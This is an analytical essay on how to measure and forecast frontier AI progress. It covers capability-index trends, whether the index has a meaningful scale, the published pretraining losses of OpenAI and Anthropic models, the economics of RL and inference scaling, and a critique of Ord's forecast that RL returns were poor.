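Company revenues show a similar effect. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

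Epoch AI's scores show how the two companies' models improved. Each pace below comes from the first and last models named.

| Company | Models compared | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | August 2025 to April 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
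| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

These figures fit nostalgebraist's account fairly well. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and has hardly sped up since, while Anthropic sped up in late 2025. OpenAI's first figure is probably too low, since GPT-4's score has a 90% range of 9 points. Anthropic's last figure depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. Leaving it out and ending with Opus 5 in July gives 18 points a year.

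If coding agents were the main cause, OpenAI should have accelerated again too, because its researchers also have capable agents. The commenter Grendel1209 (2026) makes this argument in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, using OpenAI's own November report. OpenAI researchers' use of AI tokens had risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. A shortage of compute for experiments would produce this pattern, though each experiment may also have become more useful. OpenAI's scores in the table end in April, so they can't rule out a later acceleration.

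The catch-up account also has a gap. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, so the account holds only if the scale of RL mattered more than its introduction.

The explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should settle near the new slope. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising, and OpenAI's should follow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

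### Lewis's objection: capability has no known scale

All these comparisons assume that one point on the index represents the same amount of capability at 130 as at 160. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that nobody has grounds for this assumption.

Saying that progress is slowing means that this year's gain is smaller than last year's. Comparing gains requires an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which every degree is the same difference in temperature. A ranking only requires scores that put people in the right order. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. The score has to reflect an ability to answer such questions, and that ability has to reflect what people mean by mathematics. If either connection is loose, the scores still rank people roughly correctly,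 but they don't show how far apart people are in ability.

The next table puts four invented models on three scales.

| Invented model | Index | Scale that doubles every 10 points | Scale with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 130 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 140 | 2 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 150 | 4 | 75 |
| Year 4 | 160 | 8 | 87.5 |

All three scales rank the models identically, but progress is steady only on the first, which resembles the ECI. It accelerates on the second, which resembles time horizons, and slows on the third, which resembles a single benchmark.

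The distances on the ECI come from the logistic function, so a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. The data don't require this. Lewis cites a comparison in which straight lines with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did. The choice of curve has only a small effect on the broad trend.

Changes in the tests are a bigger problem. The index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the capability values show only the order of the models. Benchmark designers also build their tests to separate the leading models of the day. The index could keep rising in a straight line even if real progress slowed while new tests covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, or accelerated while new tests covered wider ones.

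Lewis thinks something like this may explain the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks came out from that year on, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Reasoning models may seem to have sped up progress partly because evaluators began giving them reasoning tests. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single test with a shallow slope.

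METR's horizons may have the same flaw, in which case they don't independently confirm the break. The task suite combines a set of very short software actions, about a quarter of the total, with a set of longer tasks. The faster trend begins roughly when models have mastered the short ones. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because small differences in reliability compound over them.

Treating capability as proportional to the horizon also gives strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research put together. Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may instead come from the time people need, which grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A steady gain in ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons.

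An evaluator could pick only benchmarks with equal slopes, so that each point on the index would represent a fixed change in the odds of a correct answer. The index would then measure skill at answering benchmark questions on a proper scale, but the link between that skill and general capability would still be unknown.

Lewis calls the case about 2024 far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if benchmarks had become more discriminating and the index had correctly allowed for it.

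### What holds on any scale

Changing the scale doesn't change the order of the models. If the newest models keep beating the old ones on sound tests, capability is still rising, whatever the scale. Nor will a different scale reveal hidden progress on tests where new models have stopped beating old ones despite having room to improve.

Newly solved tasks can show progress without a scale, because we only need to see whether the task was done, such as whether a team of agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions with specific evidence, such as using security incidents and insurance premiums to assess cyber risk, and considers economic figures the least bad general summary.

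A sudden break is sturdier than a gradual slowdown. Let z = g(y) be any smooth rescaling of the index, y, that keeps the order. Then

dz/dt = g′(y) × dy/dt

Just before and just after a break, y is the same, so g′(y) is the same too. If the slope of y doubles at the break, the slope of z also doubles. During a gradual slowdown, y changes and g′(y) changes with it, so the slopes of y and z need not change by the same factor.

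A break can still be false if the scale has a kink at the score where the break appears, which is in effect Lewis's explanation of 2024. Splitting the trend by company can test this, because a kink should affect each company when its models pass that score, whatever the date. Anthropic's pace changed at about 147 points, in autumn 2025. OpenAI passed that score with o3 in April 2025, and its pace fell from 18 points a year before then to 14 in the year after. So a kink at 147 probably doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

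The 2024 break holds up less well on this test. OpenAI's best score rose from 129 to 137 between August and September 2024. Anthropic also gained points quickly in that part of the scale, at 17 points a year between 130 and 142, then slowed to 9 points a year until September 2025. The scale may be stretched there, as we would expect from Lewis's account. But Anthropic reached 142 with its first reasoning model, so a real gain would produce the same pattern.

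An evaluator should call a plateau on an index only after at least two flat quarters in which several leading companies released major models. The flat stretch should also appear in each company's own trend, in raw scores on tests where models can still improve, and in a count of tasks that no earlier model had solved. If only the slope of the index has fallen, and new models still beat older ones and solve new tasks, the index cannot show whether progress has slowed or the scale has changed.

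## The checks applied: AI pretraining from 2024 to 2026

For several years, AI developers had improved each generation of language models mainly by pretraining larger networks on more text. In November 2024, three news organisations reported within a week of each other that this was no longer working as well.

The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival laboratory, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long predicted such a plateau, took the reports as confirmation.

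Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that there was no wall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling would probably continue, though a shortage of data might stop it. Neither company published its loss figures, so outsiders had to choose between the accounts of anonymous employees, executives with products to sell, and a founder whose new company was looking for a different approach.

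### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released. According to OpenAI's launch figures, it solved 37% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model trained with RL to reason at length, solved 87%. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service that July.

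Figures the companies published in late 2026 show more clearly what happened. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets OpenAI's pretraining losses beside the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
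| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the others and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points higher with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to RL.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released that August, than GPT-4.5, which would be new for a flagship model. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training.

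An example shows why the returns could differ so much. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on RL. Increasing RL tenfold would cost an extra $9 million, while increasing pretraining tenfold would cost an extra $900 million and require chips the developer may not have. When GPT-4.5 came out, Altman said OpenAI had run out of GPUs.

The advantage lasts for only two such steps, because by then RL also costs $100 million. A comment on LessWrong, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, argued that RL had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If the acceleration soon stopped, it would bring the long-term trend in time horizons forward by less than a year in total.

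The other reason people gave for the slowdown was a shortage of data. In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. Patel and Han (2026) give this worry some support in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with every combination of data sets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If data has been the main source of progress, a shortage would slow further progress.

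The shortage may not happen, however. Developers also train on synthetic data, which models generate. Patel and Han did not test how much human text it can replace. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messier data.

### What "stalled" can mean

People who said that pretraining had stalled were making at least three different claims, often without separating them.

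One is that the scaling law broke. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of smaller models to predict the loss of a larger one. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + kC^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and k and α are constants. If the law breaks, a large new model has a higher loss than the curve predicts.

Diminishing returns are part of the law, so they alone are not a break from it. Suppose α is 0.07 and the removable part of the loss is 0.40. Ten times the compute cuts that part by about 15%, to 0.34. The next tenfold increase brings it to 0.29, and the one after that to 0.25. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less, even though the law still holds.

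Nobody published evidence of a break in the loss curve in 2024. The press reports described how well models did at tasks, and Marcus relied on those reports. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 later showed that a larger run could still reduce loss. It doesn't show whether the model matched the predicted curve, because OpenAI has not released the training compute.

The claim that the input stopped growing has better support. The pseudonymous commenter gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. GPT-5's smaller training run and the loss figures both fit that account. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical losses, and so do the three versions of Claude Sonnet that Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, at 0.279. The simplest explanation is that each company kept improving the same base model, or very similar ones, through post-training. A flat line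 like this means that no better base model reached the public. The companies may have tried larger runs that failed or produced models too expensive to sell, or they may not have tried any.

The last claim is that each step mattered less to users. The reports about Orion were mostly evidence for this. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that everything was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. The AECI suggests that the gain was larger than his description implies. GPT-4.5 led GPT-4o by 10 points, and the best scores on the ECI, a similar scale, have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was worth roughly nine months of progress. But GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and few customers wanted it when cheaper reasoning models scored higher.

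Raschka thinks OpenAI's figures support the view that pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring compared with RL. This is a fair reply to people who thought the scaling law had broken, but it doesn't describe the models OpenAI sold between 2023 and 2025, whose loss hardly changed except in GPT-4.5.

### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, partly to support a proposal for common limits on AI development. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

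Because the loss is an average of logarithms, e^(−loss) gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token. It was 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference compounds with each token, so for 100 tokens of typical code, GPT-6.2 Astra would assign the real text about 3 million times as much probability as GPT-4 would (e^(0.149 × 100)).

Researchers at METR fitted these losses with a line that bends once, the same kind of model Epoch AI used for the capabilities index. Cotra and Denain put the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

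The exact ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll reports that METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10 times. This is partly because the early slope is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. The early slope also depends heavily on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when loss fell by about 0.08. It fell by only 0.008 from GPT-4 to o3, more than two years later. At least seven of the 13 models came out before the bend, so at most six determine the later slope. The later slope in absolute terms, about 0.156 a year, is a better summary than the ratio.

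A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, might also distort the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 910/950, or about 0.96. A later model that scores 0.904 with the new tokenizer would then be noticeably better than GPT-4, even though 0.904 is close to GPT-4's 0.91.

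Such a correction could make the flat stretch less flat, but it could not remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

The choice of test data is a more serious problem. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Another criticism is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make loss on code fall faster than loss on other writing. OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three moved closely together. That makes the criticism less worrying, but the agreement was weaker between individual data sets, and OpenAI tested on only one, its own codebase. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

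### A new pace or a backlog?

If the fall is real, pretraining research may have sped up, perhaps with help from AI. The fall could also come from the backlog of unused research that gw proposed as the explanation.

gw criticises METR's analysis for leaving the backlog out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's bend. By gw's estimate, OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four. That would have left enough time to fix the old problems and scale up further.

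A rough calculation shows how much of the fall a backlog might explain. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, each half-step in GPT version numbers meant about ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, so the calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.034. Loss fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. To produce that fall alone, compute would have had to grow by a factor of 10^(0.115/0.034), or about 2,400, which is far too much for the time available.

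Better algorithms and data have the same effect as extra compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Over two years, that is equivalent to using 36 times as much compute. Combined with a training run ten times larger, it is equivalent to 360 times as much, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.087, or three quarters of the total.

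The estimate could be too high or too low. Epoch AI's sixfold figure includes improvements in post-training, which don't lower pretraining loss, so the backlog may have been smaller. The change of tokenizer may have hidden some of GPT-4.5's gain, in which case each tenfold increase was worth more than 0.034. Still, a backlog of this size could explain most of the fall even if research didn't speed up.

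The next year or so of data should help show whether the loss is falling faster because of a backlog or because of faster research. The curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up a backlog, whereas faster research would keep the loss falling at close to the new rate. The unreleased model came only months after the others, which is too soon to settle the question.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December 2026. These are some of the figures 机器之心 reports.

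| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

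The two companies used different test data, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict text better than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, until November. Part of that increase comes from ending the second period with an unreleased model. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also had the same loss, so most of the later fall came after June. According to Techkoll, METR likewise finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

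If AI assistance had suddenly transformed pretraining research everywhere, we would expect the two curves to bend more alike. The difference fits gw's account better, since Anthropic had less of a backlog to release. But two curves measured on different data are weak evidence about a whole industry.

Kaplan also writes in Anthropic's essay that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so these Claude models used less than five times as much training compute.

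Outsiders had tended to assume much larger runs. When Mythos appeared, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and so was perhaps five times as large. That may be true of Mythos, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, but it does not work as a general account of 2026. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

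So pretraining could improve without much more compute per run. Someone who watched only the size of training runs would have missed much of the recovery.

### Why capability did not jump with the loss

OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but Techkoll reports no corresponding break in its models' scores on either the ECI or METR's own capability index, the MCI. METR would have expected one because loss is probably related to several aspects of intelligence.

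GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the AECI. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3. That gain works out to about 17 points a year over the 19 months between the two releases, about the same pace as OpenAI's models had kept since late 2024.

METR suggests that the balance between pretraining and skill at using extra output tokens has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Between 2024 and 2025, the models learned to reason at length while their loss stayed flat. In 2026 the loss fell, and the gains from longer reasoning may have slowed. The combined gains could then rise steadily, with no break in the index. If this is right, OpenAI's progress shifted away from pretraining and then partly back to it.

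The same pattern could arise if OpenAI's test data make the fall look larger than it was, or if OpenAI had not yet finished adapting its RL to the new base models. Testing successive OpenAI models with reasoning switched off, or limited to a small token budget, would help tell these explanations apart. If METR's explanation is right, the 2026 models should improve unusually fast in these tests.

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

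### The five checks at three dates

An evaluator who applied the five checks to the leading models at the end of 2024, at the end of 2025 and in December 2026 would have found the following.

| Check | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the test have room? | Yes: GPT-4o solved 9% of AIME | Little on SWE-bench Verified, plenty on FrontierMath | Little on GPQA Diamond, more on newer tests |
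| Does more inference-time compute help? | Yes, and it helps o1 more than GPT-4o | Yes, and newer models can use much larger budgets | Yes, but newer models gain more on only some tests |
| Do tools and scaffolds matter? | Yes: up to 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes: specialised scaffolds usually win | It depends: from almost nothing to nearly 30 points |
| Does the gain cost more? | Yes: about $3,000 a task for o3 on ARC-AGI | Yes for each new gain, but prices are falling fast | Temporarily: GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at 15% of the cost |
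| Do many tests agree? | Too early to say | Yes: the ECI has risen faster since 2024 | Yes: still rising, without a break to match the loss |

The conclusion about inference-time compute has held up best. OpenAI published its o1 results two months before the press reports about Orion, and anyone who compared them with GPT-4o's could see that capability was still rising. That comparison was a more useful response to the reports than asking whether Altman or Sutskever was more credible.

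The cost check was accurate in 2024 but soon went out of date. An evaluator who concluded from o3's price that reasoning would stay expensive would have been wrong within about a year. Reasoning still needed the extra tokens Ord counted, but their price kept falling.

The comparison across many tests could not have given a useful result in late 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster trend to April 2024, which would have left only eight months of data after the change. By late 2025 there was enough data. Lewis's objection leaves the acceleration in doubt, but it would not have supported the fear that AI had stopped improving, because new models kept beating old ones.

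The scaffold results are harder to use here. They show that a model's score in 2024 depended heavily on the software around it, but few people at the time ran old and new models in both old and new scaffolds, so we can't say how much of the progress in those years came from tools.

For both 2024 and 2025, the checks together correctly showed that progress in capability had moved. They could not show whether pretraining itself was finished, though many people concluded that it was. Determining that would have required the plot of loss against training compute, which outsiders still don't have.

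### How pretraining could recover

Without that plot, an observer in late 2025 still had several reasons to think that pretraining might start moving again.

Methods kept improving whether or not anyone used them in a very large run. At a sixfold improvement each year, a developer who postponed a run for two years would need only a thirty-sixth of the compute to reach the same result, though part of that saving comes from post-training.

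New data centres were also on the way. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to keep growing until 2026, when single AI companies would have campuses that draw a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure, so that forecast remains unconfirmed.

The case for scaling RL instead of pretraining also weakened as spending on RL grew. For the example developer who spends $100 million on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL initially costs a hundredth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Once each stage costs $100 million, scaling either one tenfold costs the same, and the developer has a reason to return to pretraining. A better base model can also make later RL more productive.

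This was enough to distinguish pretraining from clock speed, which physics limited however long chip designers waited. A shortage of chips, runs that had gone wrong and a better use for the money were holding back larger pretraining runs, and any of these could change within a year or two. It would not have let an observer predict that OpenAI's loss would fall from about 0.9 to 0.76 within a year.

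## Forecasting after progress has changed axis

A forecaster who knew in late 2025 that gains had moved from pretraining to reasoning still had to predict progress in 2026. Extending the trend line on a capability index would have worked fairly well that year, but this method can't predict when the trend will change. Forecasting each axis separately is safer, because each grows at its own rate and has its own limit.

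1. List the axes on which the checks found gains, such as RL compute, inference-time compute, tools and better training methods. Include any that have stalled.
2. Estimate how fast developers are increasing each one, and how much a tenfold increase adds to the score when the other inputs stay fixed.
3. Find what will stop the increase, such as a budget, a shortage of chips or the price of human labour, and calculate when.
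4. Add up the contributions for each future year, with slower growth on any axis that has reached its limit.
5. Give a probability that a new axis appears or a stalled one resumes, and say how much it would add.

Holding the other inputs fixed matters because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and new algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But with only the 2025 compute, the new algorithms do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so they are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing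 should use 2.5.

### How much room is left

The developer in the earlier example spends $100 million on pretraining each model and 1% as much on RL. If RL spending grows tenfold a year and pretraining spending stays the same, the two will be equal in two years.

| Year | Pretraining ($ million) | RL ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
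| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

In general, the time until RL catches up is

t = log(1/s) / log(g/p)

where s is RL spending as a share of pretraining, and g and p are the yearly growth factors of RL and pretraining. If pretraining doubles every year, RL takes 2.9 years to catch up.

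From then on, RL spending can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. If that budget triples every year, RL spending grows by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3), and RL's yearly contribution falls by about half. Moving all the pretraining money into RL would double RL spending once and leave nothing for a new base model.

The same calculation works for spending per task, with the price of human work as the limit. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that coding tools such as Anthropic's could do a one-hour coding task for $0.30, while a person would charge $30. Spending could therefore grow 100-fold before reaching that limit. If it grows by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for frontier models, the AI will cost as much as the person after 1.6 to 4.2 years.

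Failures and checking reduce this room. If half the attempts fail and checking each attempt costs $10, a successful task costs $30, the same as a person, once the AI's bill reaches $5 an attempt, because ($5 + $10)/0.5 = $30. The bill can then grow only 17-fold, which takes 2.6 years at threefold growth a year. But some users will pay more than the human price for urgent work or work that no person can do.

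Scarce chips could also use up the room by raising prices, without making any model better. Todd put the rent of an H100 at about $2 an hour and guessed that it could run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Each would then cost 20 cents an hour, compared with about $50 an hour for a white-collar worker in the US, so chip owners could raise their prices a lot before users went back to hiring people. Compute prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote.

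### Adding the axes together

Suppose an index is rising by 14 points a year. In this invented breakdown, RL compute grows tenfold a year until it matches pretraining compute, then threefold a year. Spending per task triples every year until it reaches the cost of paying a human to do the task.

| Source of gains | Points per tenfold increase | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Year 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
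| RL compute | 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Spending per task | 6.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pretraining, algorithms and data | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total, points a year | | 14 | 11.9 | 8.9 |

Two of the three sources run into limits, but progress slows by only about a third. The forecast is most sensitive to the bottom row, which is also the hardest to predict.

Forecasters have only a short history from which to estimate the chance of a new axis. Frontier AI has had two clear changes of axis since 2020: the arrival of RL-trained reasoning in 2024 and the renewed fall in pretraining loss in 2026. Two events in six years suggest a chance of 1 − e^(−2/6), or 28%, in any one year, and 49% over two years. The one-year estimate falls to 15% if only one event is counted and rises to 49% if four are.

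If a new axis would add 5 points a year, the forecast for year 3 is roughly even odds between 12 and 17 points. The average is about 14, the same as today's pace. This is one way a trend can stay straight for years even though each of its components follows a curve. Because neither outcome is 14, the forecaster should still publish both.

The probability should be higher if a candidate is already working on a small scale. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes one, compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving when it uses more tokens on a task than it ever did in training. Some newer models improve well past their training maximum, though for other models the extra tokens may do nothing, which Tillman thinks was true of o1. Tillman measures compute extrapolation by a ceiling and a slope. If a model used at most 100,000 tokens per task in training and improves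 up to 2 million, its ceiling is 20 times its training maximum. A slope of 0.5 means that tokens beyond the maximum add half of what the earlier curve would predict.

Tillman thinks labs began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress toward a solution. Outsiders rarely know how many tokens a developer used per task in training, so they cannot measure it directly. A forecaster could reasonably treat it as an extension of the inference-time axis, with no known limit.

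### Ord's estimate of how RL scales

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) contains the best-known forecast based on limits of this kind. The forecast starts from two charts that OpenAI released with o1, both showing scores on the AIME mathematics contest. In one, 100 times more inference-time compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. In the other, 100 times more RL training raises it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

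Later models fitted the pattern. During the training of o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord assumed that o3 had ten times as much RL training as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. The rule predicts this, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

Ord's explanation is that RL gives a model very little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting any feedback.

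RL scaling looks even worse when compared with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates that inference would have to grow 1,000-fold to match such a step. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would have to grow 1,000,000-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that RL already used as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4 in July 2025. From that level, a 1,000,000-fold increase would take a million data centres the size of xAI's. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument because one of the two estimates comes from programs that play board games.

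Ord forecast one more jump in reasoning from scaling RL, then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". With pretraining stalled as well, further gains from compute would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which Ord concluded "lengthens timelines". The version of the essay dated a month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two".

Results available at the time supported this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that greatly scaled-up RL might bring METR's time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Instead, progress sped up somewhat, without a very large jump. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

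There are three main objections to the estimate.

- **Elicitation.** The AIME charts cover tasks that o1 could already do some of the time. Epoch AI points out that more RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any number of tokens, and no amount of inference can substitute for RL there. But the charts also leave out other ways of using inference, such as choosing the best of many attempts, which could make inference look even better by comparison.
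- **Better algorithms.** Epoch AI cites experiments, on a much smaller scale, in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope in Ord's chart would cut the 10,000 to 100. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little, and Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied training tasks have probably improved its returns since then.
- **Reuse of reasoning.** When developers distil long reasoning into later models, some of the money spent on inference improves training, which Ord's comparison treats as a separate expense. Epoch AI describes this mainly as a way to make smaller models cheaper. How much it improves the strongest models is less clear.

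Epoch AI also calls the data thin, because the o1 charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord's November version includes a copy of the charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor of 100 but adds no data points. The estimate fairly describes how OpenAI's early RL scaled on contest mathematics, but it is a poor basis for predicting RL's returns several years later on other kinds of work.

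### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Ord's forecast of slower progress has not come true yet. The best scores on the ECI have kept rising, and METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled since October 2025, when Ord's essay appeared. The forecast's premise about pretraining also failed in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses fell.

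The narrower claim that returns to RL compute are poor could still be right. Developers keep their RL spending confidential, and the claim is compatible with Kaplan's account, in which better algorithms have contributed more than compute. Ord counted only the gains from adding compute. His estimate of those gains may have been accurate, but his forecast of total progress was wrong because it left out the gains from better algorithms.

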